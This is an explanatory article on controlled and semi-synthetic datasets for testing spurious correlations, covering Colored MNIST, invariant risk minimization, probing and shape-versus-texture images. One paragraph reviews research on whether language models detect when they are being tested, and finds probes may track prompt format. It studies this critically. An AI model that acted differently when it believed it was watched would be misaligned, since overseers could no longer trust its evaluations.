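# Controlled datasets for testing spurious correlations and concept disentanglement in neural networks

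## Why networks are tested on data with known features

A controlled dataset is a collection of images, sentences or other inputs that researchers have made or altered so that they can vary chosen properties independently. For example, cows in ordinary photographs mostly stand on grass, but a controlled dataset can include just as many cows standing on sand. Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples and store what they have learned as a large set of numbers, which nobody can simply read as rules. Controlled datasets help researchers find out which properties of an input a trained network depends on, and whether the methods for explaining networks give correct answers.

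A network can reach high accuracy by relying on a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to guess from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. They also trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to guessing when position no longer predicted the shape. An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because it comes from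 the same source as the training set and contains the same correlation.

### A worked example

If a dataset has 500 images of red squares and 500 of blue circles, a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour can both tell the squares from the circles without error. Another million images of the same two types would not distinguish the rules. A second set of 1,000 images with all four combinations of shape and colour in equal numbers would, because the colour rule would get only half of them right.

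| Image | First set | Second set | Shape rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 500 | 250 | right | right |
| Blue square | 0 | 250 | right | wrong |
| Red circle | 0 | 250 | right | wrong |
| Blue circle | 500 | 250 | right | right |

On the second set, the shape rule still scores 100% but the colour rule scores 50%, because the two rules disagree on the blue squares and red circles and agree on all other images. A trained network may not follow either rule consistently. If it classifies all the red squares and blue circles correctly and follows shape on 60% of the conflicting images, its outputs score 80% when shape is the correct answer, and the same outputs score 70% when colour is.

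In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on simple shapes whose colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, then scored them on all combinations. If every property has L possible values, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% on that cue and 1/L on each of the others. Here each property had three values. All three types scored near 100% on colour. Two scored the predicted 33.3% on the other cues, while the third also picked up some size, shape and orientation. The ranking was much the same across ten random starting points, and when the researchers left colour out, size took its place. They attribute the preference to simplicity, because colour has a shorter description than shape and far more settings of a network's weights produce the simpler rule.

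In the same experiment on photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, but none of the three explained their perfect score on the matched images. The networks had probably also used some other cue that nobody had labelled. This kind of test can detect reliance only on properties that the experimenters thought to vary.

### The terms, and who decides that a cue is spurious

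A factor is a property of the input that the dataset's maker sets, such as shape, colour or verb tense. The intended cue is the factor the task's designer wants the model to use, such as shape in a task of classifying objects by shape. A spurious cue, such as colour in the same task, predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

Correlation strength is how closely a factor goes together with the label, or with another factor, in a dataset. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, set it as a probability, in images with ten shapes and ten colours. At 1, every triangle is red. At 0.5, half the triangles are red and the rest take other colours at random. At 0.1, colour carries no information about shape. Reliance is how much a network's output changes when one factor changes and the others stay fixed, as when a red square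 is made blue. Because correlation strength is a property of the data and reliance is a property of the network, one can't be used as a measure of the other. In the training images of Scimeca and colleagues, all the cues had the maximum correlation strength, yet the networks relied on them to very different degrees.

The phrase "no meaningful connection" comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, who add that only expertise in the subject can settle whether a cue is spurious. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag has no bearing on a child's age, but the X-rays alone do not show this. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, explain this with the example of moonlight and the tides,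 which both follow the phase of the moon although neither causes the other. That definition is unsuitable here because either could still predict the other well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang surveyed, only 12 appealed to causation. Far more objected that a correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was unlike what a human would use (53), and some gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user wanted.

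The maker of a controlled dataset decides which feature is the intended cue and which is spurious by choosing the labels. If the maker relabels the 1,000 images by colour instead of shape, colour becomes the intended cue and shape the spurious one, even though the images stay the same.

### Three claims about a concept

Researchers make three claims about a network and a concept, and often treat one as if it established the next. The first is that the concept can be recovered from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and answer. The second is that the network uses the concept, in the sense of reliance defined above. The third is that an explanation correctly shows whether the network uses the concept.

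A feature attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to the prediction, and a heatmap displays those scores. The heatmap shows where the important parts are but not which of their properties mattered. If it highlights a red square, for example, the prediction could have depended on the square's colour or its shape.

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activations that researchers interpret as representing a human concept, such as "striped". They usually find it by comparing the activations for images with and without the concept. They then check whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for a given class.

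A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, without changing the network. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information that is correlated with the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each of its units, called latents, has its own direction, which researchers hope will match one concept.

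Steering means changing a network's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, to change its behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that, because steering intervenes on the network, it tests whether the network uses a feature more rigorously than just reading the feature from the activations does.

### Readable but not used

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can detect a feature in a network even when there is no reason to expect the network to use it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one experiment they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of them. Because tense never varied, it could not help a network choose an answer. They then froze the trained networks and fitted a probe to tell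 past from present tense in other sentences. The probe was right 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary text, in which tense varied, it was right 80 to 83% of the time.

Most of the information came from the word embeddings, numerical codes for words that other software had learned from large amounts of text. When the networks started from random codes instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 61 and 63%, still above chance.

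The experiment has two weak points. First, Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic parser whose tense labels matched the standard ones only 89% of the time, so it may have let some present-tense sentences through. To address this, they used artificial strings of letters. The task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Second, nobody changed the tense of a sentence to see whether the answer changed. Tense was useless during training, but that does not quite measure whether the network relied on it.

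Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counted black shapes on a grid. They swapped its activations between images with different counts. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations of those patches did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered little, yet the swap could change the answer from one to two. A poor probe result therefore does not prove that part of a network has no effect on its answer.

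In language models too, a probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a probe that predicts whether a statement is true into sparse autoencoder latents. Removing latents that mattered to the probe but ranked low for the model's own output changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing latents that ranked high for both changed up to 27%, and removing a random set changed 1%. The share of activation variation a feature accounts for also doesn't show how well the network computes it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that computed an easy feature and a hard one equally well, though the easy one accounted for over half of the variation in its activations and the hard one for about 5%.

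Even the first claim needs care, because a probe also learns from examples and can take a shortcut of its own. Several studies had used probes to argue that language models detect when they are being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) noticed that the test prompts in such studies look like exam questions and the everyday prompts look like chat. She crossed the prompt's purpose with its format, as in the squares and circles above. A probe trained in the usual way had learned the format, since it classed 94.5% of everyday requests as tests when they were rewritten as exam questions, and none of the test prompts written as chat. A probe trained on all four combinations misclassified only 7.2% of the everyday requests in exam format and recognized all the test prompts in chat format.

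That recovery may be overstated. The conversational test prompts were opening lines from a separate collection of dialogues, which Devbunova describes as an approximation, and the second probe might partly have learned to recognise that collection. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 32 open models to classify the same prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.622. One model that had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts dropped to 0.508 on these prompts.

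The third claim can be false even when the network works correctly. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs and ignores the hospital's marker on the X-ray. An auditor checks it on images from a hospital where the marker and the disease nearly always occur together. Any method that looks for image features accompanying the diagnosis will report the marker as important, although adding or removing it would not change the model's diagnosis. To catch this error, the auditor needs a ground-truth explanation, which is the explanation a correct method should give, known from how the data or the model was made.

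### Synthetic and semi-synthetic data

In fully synthetic data, such as the coloured shapes and the strings of letters, a program generates the whole input. The dataset's creator knows every factor that went into it and can produce any combination in any quantity. But synthetic data is less realistic, so a method that separates red from square on a plain background may do much worse on photographs, where concepts are less clearly defined and many vary together.

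Semi-synthetic data are natural data with a known artificial feature added. Colored MNIST, for example, adds colour to handwritten digits. In a bone-age estimation task, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Since they knew where the tag was, they knew that the right heatmap for a network relying on it would highlight only the tag. The rest of the image keeps its natural correlations, which the dataset's maker does not control. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier dataset, which placed objects in photographs of scenes, for this lack of control. They argue that with real images it is hard to establish how concepts and predictions are truly related, or how similar two concepts are to begin with.

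With either type of data, knowing which features are present doesn't show which ones a network has learned. A network may fail to pick up a planted cue, so Adebayo and colleagues checked by adding the tag to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the tag's class. They treated the network as reliant on the tag if the figure was above 85%, and as normal only if it stayed below 10% for every class and every artificial cue they tried. Even drawing everything from scratch doesn't rule out cues that the maker never planned. In the pictures of stars and moons, the moons were slightly smaller, so a network could also have told them apart by counting white pixels.

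## Coloured digits: a cue that reverses at test time

In the example of red squares and blue circles, shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. In Colored MNIST, both cues are imperfect, but colour is the better predictor during training, so ordinary training favours colour, the spurious cue. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the dataset to test a training method meant to ignore colour. They started from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Many later papers have reused Colored MNIST, and several dispute what the original results mean.

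### What the numbers are for

The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A program prepares each image in three steps:

1. It gives the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. With probability 0.25 it flips that label. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. It colours the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that with probability *p* it swaps the two colours.

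The value of *p* depends on the environment, a part of the data that shares one set of conditions. The two training environments have *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.1, and the test environment has *p* = 0.9.

Because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a network that reads every digit perfectly is still wrong on a quarter of the images. Colour is assigned from the label after the flip, so it carries information about the flips that shape lacks. Both training values of *p* are below 0.25, so colour predicts the label better than shape does in training. The two values differ so that a method that compares the environments can detect that colour's link with the label varies while shape's does not. At the test value of *p* the link is reversed, so most images labelled 1 are green.

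Given these numbers, a rule that uses only colour should be right on 80% of the images where *p* is 0.2 and 90% where it is 0.1, or 85% of the training images overall, but on only 10% of the test images. A rule that uses only shape should be right on 75% of both training and test images. Combining the two cues can't beat 85% in training, because colour is right almost twice as often as shape when they conflict, so the best combined rule follows colour.

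| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The last three rows are averages over ten runs, as reported by Arjovsky and colleagues. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, minimises the average error over all the pooled training images.

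Its training accuracy of 87.4% is above the 85% that any rule based on shape and colour can reach, so the network must have memorised some individual labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is above the 10% that a pure colour rule would reach, for which there are two possible explanations that these accuracies cannot distinguish. The network may have used both cues, following shape on about 11% of the images where shape and colour conflict. Or it may have followed colour throughout, with random departures on about 9% of the images, which memorising noisy labels can cause.

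The greyscale network had no colour to use. It scored 73.0%, the score expected from a network that puts 96% of new digits in the correct group. Its training accuracy gives no sign of memorising.

Invariant risk minimization scored far higher on the test set than ordinary training did. But the network's accuracy fell by 3.9 points from training to testing, and a network that ignored colour should score about the same on both. Following colour on roughly 5% of the images would produce that drop, though this estimate is rough because test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. The network also scored about four points below the shape rule in training, so colour explains less than half of its shortfall on the test set. The rest seems to come from misreading the digits.

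### Invariant risk minimization

The method rests on the idea that a feature worth using should have the same relation to the label wherever the data come from. Arjovsky and colleagues divide a network into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. They look for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

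$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment *e*. Solving this directly is very expensive, because checking each candidate representation means finding the best classifier for every environment. The practical version, called IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

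$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Now Φ is the whole network, which outputs a single number, and *w* is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the error in an environment would change if all the network's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when the outputs are, on the whole, as confident as they should be in that environment. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary error.

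*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified dataset that makes the penalty easy to calculate. Each image is reduced to two values, one for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1 like the label, and the error is half the squared difference between output and label. If a rule outputs *c* times the colour value, the gradient is *c*² − *c*(1 − 2*p*). This is zero at *c* = 0.6 when *p* is 0.2 and at *c* = 0.8 when *p* is 0.1, so the only colour rule with zero gradient in both environments is *c* = 0, which ignores colour. The same calculation for shape gives *c* = 0.5 in both environments, because a quarter of the labels are flipped in each.

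The size of λ then determines which cue the model learns to use. A colour rule with the compromise value *c* = 0.7 has a total error of 0.51 over the two environments, against 0.75 for the shape rule, which is why ordinary training produces a colour rule. The colour rule's squared gradients add up to 0.0098, so the shape rule has the lower penalised error once λ is above about 25. Experimenters usually set λ much higher, often at 10,000 or more.

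Good results on Colored MNIST do not show that this idea is needed. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of method, which makes the features of each class look alike across environments, could in principle solve the task equally well. Such a method requires only that the digits and the proportions of the labels be the same in every environment, as they are in all three here.

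### How the design decides the result

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, changed one setting of the dataset at a time. They first kept the average *p* in training at 0.2 and varied the difference in *p* between the two environments. If there is no difference, no method can identify which cue is unstable. Invariant risk minimization scored above chance on the test set once the difference reached 0.05, and its score approached their greyscale network's 70.6% as the difference grew.

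They also removed the label flips, so that shape predicted the label perfectly while colour was still right on 85% of the training images. Ordinary training scored 92.7% on the reversed test colours, slightly better than invariant risk minimization at 91.0%, and the greyscale network scored 97.9%. The collapse to 17% in the original experiment therefore depends on the 25% of flipped labels, which make shape a weaker cue than colour. Colour can still lower test accuracy when it is the weaker cue. With the flips restored and colour right on only 60% of the training images, ordinary training scored 61.6% on the test set, ten points below both invariant risk minimization and the greyscale network.

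In another experiment, Choe and colleagues also varied the link between shape and label by flipping more labels in one training environment than in the other. When the two flip rates differed by 0.1, which was also the difference in *p*, the accuracy of invariant risk minimization fell to about 50%. With larger differences, it fell towards that of ordinary training. The method favours whichever cue varies less between environments, so it favours the intended cue only if the dataset's maker has made that cue the more stable one.

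Kamath and colleagues found a case in which the practical method relies on colour more than ordinary training does. They flipped only 10% of the labels and set *p* to 0.2 and 0.25, so shape was the stronger cue as well as the stable one. In the two-value dataset, the exact form of invariant risk minimization finds the shape rule, but the practical form, which uses a dummy multiplier, finds a rule that outputs 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29 when they conflict. The first output is slightly too large and the second is too small. The penalty is still zero because it measures only the overall size of the outputs, and the two errors cancel. When colour reverses, this rule's error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the shape rule. Extra training environments do not help as long as *p* stays below 0.28 in all of them.

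The failure was milder with real networks and coloured digits, and the two methods performed about equally. Kamath and colleagues then swapped the cues' roles, making colour stable and the digit unstable. This swap changes nothing in the two-value dataset, so any difference must come from how a network processes colour and shape. The failure was clearest after the swap, in networks that handled colour and shape in separate branches.

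*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents Colored MNIST Plus, a dataset with three colours. In one training environment, 90% of the images show the digits 0–4, apart from label flips, and those images are mostly green. In the other, only 10% do, and those are mostly blue. The images of 5–9 are mostly red in both. A network can therefore use colour to identify which environment an image came from and predict the label from that environment's usual mix. Requiring one classifier to suit every environment does not prevent this, because the requirement applies only where the environments produce the same features, and here the network can produce different features for each environment.

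When 80% of the images had their usual colour, invariant risk minimization scored 58.0% on the test set, against 30.2% for ordinary training and 73.1% for a greyscale network. When 90% had their usual colour, invariant risk minimization scored 49.3%. Guo and colleagues added a second penalty that makes the features of each class similar across environments. This raised the score to 70.2% in the easier version but made no difference in the harder one.

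This is compatible with Choe and colleagues' finding that a larger difference between environments helps, because the two experiments increase different kinds of difference. In the original design and in theirs, both labels are about equally common in every environment, so a network can infer almost nothing about the label from the environment. In Colored MNIST Plus, it can infer the right label from the environment 90% of the time.

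### Who chooses the model

Every training method has settings, such as λ and the size of the network, and researchers usually try many combinations and keep the best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for coping with new environments is incomplete unless it specifies how to make this choice. Both had also worked on the original invariant risk minimization paper. They compared three procedures in DomainBed, a set of programs for testing such methods on seven image datasets:

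- choosing the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training environments;
- leaving out one training environment at a time, scoring each combination of settings on the missing one, and retraining the best on all of them;
- choosing by accuracy on images from the test environment, with only 20 tries allowed.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the last procedure a valid way to compare methods, because it uses information that nobody would have in practice. On Colored MNIST, however, the choice of procedure matters more than the choice of method. When they selected models on held-out training images, ordinary training scored 10.0% on the reversed colours and invariant risk minimization scored 10.1%. Colour predicts the label in those held-out images just as it does in the training images, so a network that follows colour scores higher on them than one that follows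 shape, and the selection discards the shape-following networks that the experiment is meant to find.

According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment chose the settings for invariant risk minimization partly by test accuracy, but chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily. To avoid that advantage, they ran both methods 100 times with random settings. Invariant risk minimization still had clearly lower test error on the original dataset. But the run that best met the training objective produced a network with higher test error than one that always outputs zero. Guo and colleagues used only training environments for selection and also found a large advantage on their own dataset. Invariant risk minimization therefore helps with many settings, but there is no dependable way to find those settings without looking at the test environment.

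Scores from DomainBed and the original paper are not directly comparable either. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the two use the dataset in completely different experimental settings. DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn for testing, including the two in which colour is a helpful cue, and averages the results, so a method can get a respectable average while failing badly on the reversed colours.

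### Random colours and reversed colours

A second dataset called colored MNIST has ten colours and keeps all ten digits as separate classes. Kim and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) uses its hardest setting. In training, each digit has its own colour, with slight random variation in shade. In testing, the colours are random. No labels are flipped, so a network that follows shape can score 100%, while one that follows colour will score about 10%, the same as guessing.

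Ordinary training scored 99.5% on the training images and 35.9% on the test images. Since only about one test image in ten has its usual colour, the network must have classified many of the others by shape. Invariant risk minimization reached 59.8%, using one environment in which colour always matched the digit and one in which it matched 90% of the time. A method that trains the network to discard colour information reached 81.8%. Sauer and Geiger did best, at 95.1%, by training on additional generated images in which shape and colour varied independently. They needed a purpose-built generator because an autoencoder designed to separate such factors still mixed colour and shape when they trained it on the coloured digits.

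Random colours show whether a network can still do the task when colour is useless. Reversed colours show whether it follows colour even when colour is misleading. The calculated scores for the two-colour dataset make the difference visible:

| Rule | Training colours | Random colours | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 85% | 50% | 10% |
| Follows shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the opposite of colour | 15% | 50% | 90% |
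| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When colours are random, a network that relies entirely on colour gets the same score as one that has learned nothing. Reversing the colours distinguishes the two, because the network that relies on colour then scores far below chance. But the reversed test misses reliance on colour in a network that has learned the opposite link, with green for 1 and red for 0. That network scores 90%, better than one that reads the digits perfectly.

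*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), by Dranker, He and Belinkov, tests models with both random and reversed cues. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and a marker word inserted into the text indicated the correct answer 80% of the time in training. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 93.5% when the marker was as reliable as in training, 85.2% when it was random and 79.2% when it was always wrong. A model trained without markers scored between 88.9% and 90.0% in all three tests. The ordinary model's shortfall against this second model was less than half as large with random markers as with markers that were always wrong.

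Invariant risk minimization raised the last two scores only to 87.2% and 83.5%. In a toy version of the task, with single letters for sentences and noisy labels as in Colored MNIST, it had scored 100% when the cue was reversed, while ordinary training scored zero. Dranker and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on real sentences partly to the strength of the intended cue. The meaning of the sentences predicted the answer about 90% of the time, more often than the marker did, so ordinary training was less likely to produce a model that depended on the marker. This agrees with what Choe and colleagues saw when they removed the flipped labels from the digits.

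### Recent use, and what accuracy leaves open

Invariant risk minimization requires somebody to divide the data into environments first. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (2025), Le, Seifert and Schlötterer used Colored MNIST to test a way to avoid this. They trained a network in the ordinary way and grouped the training images by the similarity of their activations in the layer before the output. Within each group, they picked out the images whose label was in the minority, which were mostly those whose colour conflicted with their label. They used these to build two new environments. Invariant risk minimization then scored 68.0% on the reversed colours, about the same as with the original environments. Ordinary training on a balanced selection of the same images scored 65.7%.

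Le and colleagues also tested their networks with *p* at values from 0.1 to 0.9. One network, trained in the ordinary way on images in which the colour link was mostly reversed, became more accurate as the test colours became more reversed. On the standard reversed test alone, this reliance on colour would have looked like success. The networks trained with invariant risk minimization scored nearly the same at every value, as expected if colour has little effect on their answers. Their best results, about 73%, matched the greyscale network and came from training environments with *p* at 0.9 and 0.1, although one of those environments has the same colour link as the standard test set.

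Their grouping of activations shows how a layer separates the images, which test accuracy does not. With *p* at 0.15, the groups were 99.99% pure in colour and 85.13% pure in label. Sorting by colour alone would give a label purity of about 85%, so the groups give no sign that this layer also separated the images by digit. With *p* at 0.2, the groups were 90.65% pure in label, more than the 80% that colour could account for, so something else must have contributed.

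A network could have the same accuracy on every test colour and still encode colour. Colour could remain easy to read from its activations without affecting its answers, as verb tense did in the sentence experiments of Ravichander and colleagues. Colour can also affect the output without changing accuracy. In the example of Kamath and colleagues with 10% of labels flipped, the shape rule and the two rules that also use colour give the same answer to every image and differ only in their confidence. Recolouring each digit and recording how much the output changes would reveal that difference and measure reliance on colour directly. A heatmap would help little, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels in these images.

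## Shape against texture in altered photographs

In Colored MNIST a program adds the spurious cue, but an ordinary photograph already contains several cues that agree with one another. A cat has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer does not show which one the network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through layers of small filters. The networks, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly chose the category that matched the texture, whereas people nearly always chose the one that matched the shape. Other researchers have since disputed both the test and the conclusion.

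### Making and scoring the images

Geirhos and colleagues first tried simpler pictures, in which objects were filled in black or reduced to their edges. The networks recognised these objects much less often than people did. But the networks had never trained on such pictures, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture. Cue-conflict images, which mix two categories, look more like photographs.

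To make the altered photographs, the researchers collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category, showing an animal's skin or fur, or many copies of a manufactured object side by side. All four networks in the study classified all the source images correctly. A style-transfer program then generated pictures that each match one object photograph in content and one texture image in the statistics of its local patterns. The researchers made 1,280 pictures, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category.

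Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither cue. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories. An answer is a shape decision if it matches the category of the outline, and a texture decision if it matches the category of the texture. If $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of each, the score is

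$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

The count excludes the 80 pictures that pair a category with itself, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, because their shape and texture don't conflict. It also excludes every answer that matches neither category, such as "dog" for the cat with elephant skin.

People chose the shape category in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, all CNNs widely used at the time. Another ten people, told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still showed a substantial shape bias.

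Whether networks classify by shape or texture depends on their training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet made shape decisions 81% of the time. The researchers used different style-transfer programs for the training and test images, so the network had not simply learned the quirks of the program that made the test images.

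A variant of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. On Stylized-ImageNet, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet using only small patches, without learning the overall shape of objects.

### Problems with the images and the score

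*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiment. First, the texture cue also carries colour and pieces of outline, so a texture decision may not depend on texture alone. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers a larger area than the shape. Third, the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have made them favour shape when they were unsure.

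*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence for the second objection. It found that removing the texture from the background of the images raised networks' shape-bias scores, although the shapes were the same. The gain was about as large as that from training on stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a control experiment when they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks still leaned towards texture, but less strongly.

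The score also doesn't show how many answers were discarded. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape decisions and 2% texture decisions gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they limited a large set of ImageNet-trained CNNs to the preselected categories, the networks matched the shape in 20% of the pictures on average and the texture in 30%, so about half of the answers did not count. With all the ImageNet labels allowed, the averages were 4% and 21%. These averages give a shape bias of 40% with the restricted labels and 16% with the full set, so the choice of permitted answers alone can change the score considerably.

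Some of the images are hard for people too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in each image, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. This makes the human preference for shape difficult to interpret, because people are unlikely to prefer a texture they do not recognise.

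As a replacement, Kim and colleagues made separate images of pure shape and pure texture from 20 new categories. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct label among all its possible answers. On this test ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But they chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, partly so that networks could recognise both kinds of image. The balanced score may reflect that choice as much as the network itself.

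### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that a conflict between cues is the wrong test of reliance. They instead removed one kind of information from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy a network kept. Their test set has 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and they altered each in four ways:

- cutting it into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, to disrupt global shape;
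- shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, to disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts;
- smoothing it with a bilateral filter, which blurs fine detail but mostly preserves edges, to suppress texture;
- converting it to greyscale, to remove colour.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and five of the 12 networks.

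| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Suppressing local shape hurt performance most in every network and in people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Better training reduces this dependence, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people. When the researchers suppressed two features at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. Networks trained on aerial and satellite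 images, however, relied more on texture, and most trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

The results conflict less with the original claim than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture of many bottles is a texture even though each bottle has an outline. A network that recognises those outlines is counted as using texture in the cue-conflict test but as using local shape in the suppression test. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with global shape, and the suppression results mostly support them on that comparison. In 11 of the 12 networks, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy more than shuffling the 3 by 3 grid did, while in people it reduced accuracy less.

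Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto the unshuffled photograph. The basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy on these images, compared with 6.9% on the shuffled ones. The drawn lines alone therefore caused about half as much loss as shuffling did, although they also interrupt some real contours. The modern networks may also have had an advantage, because some common training methods cover or replace parts of an image, which resembles shuffling.

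### Are the alterations equally severe?

A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing because it relies more on shape, or because shuffling destroys more of the information anyone would need. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information and a bilateral filter left 52% of the texture information. But these percentages come from different measurements, so comparing them cannot establish which alteration is more severe.

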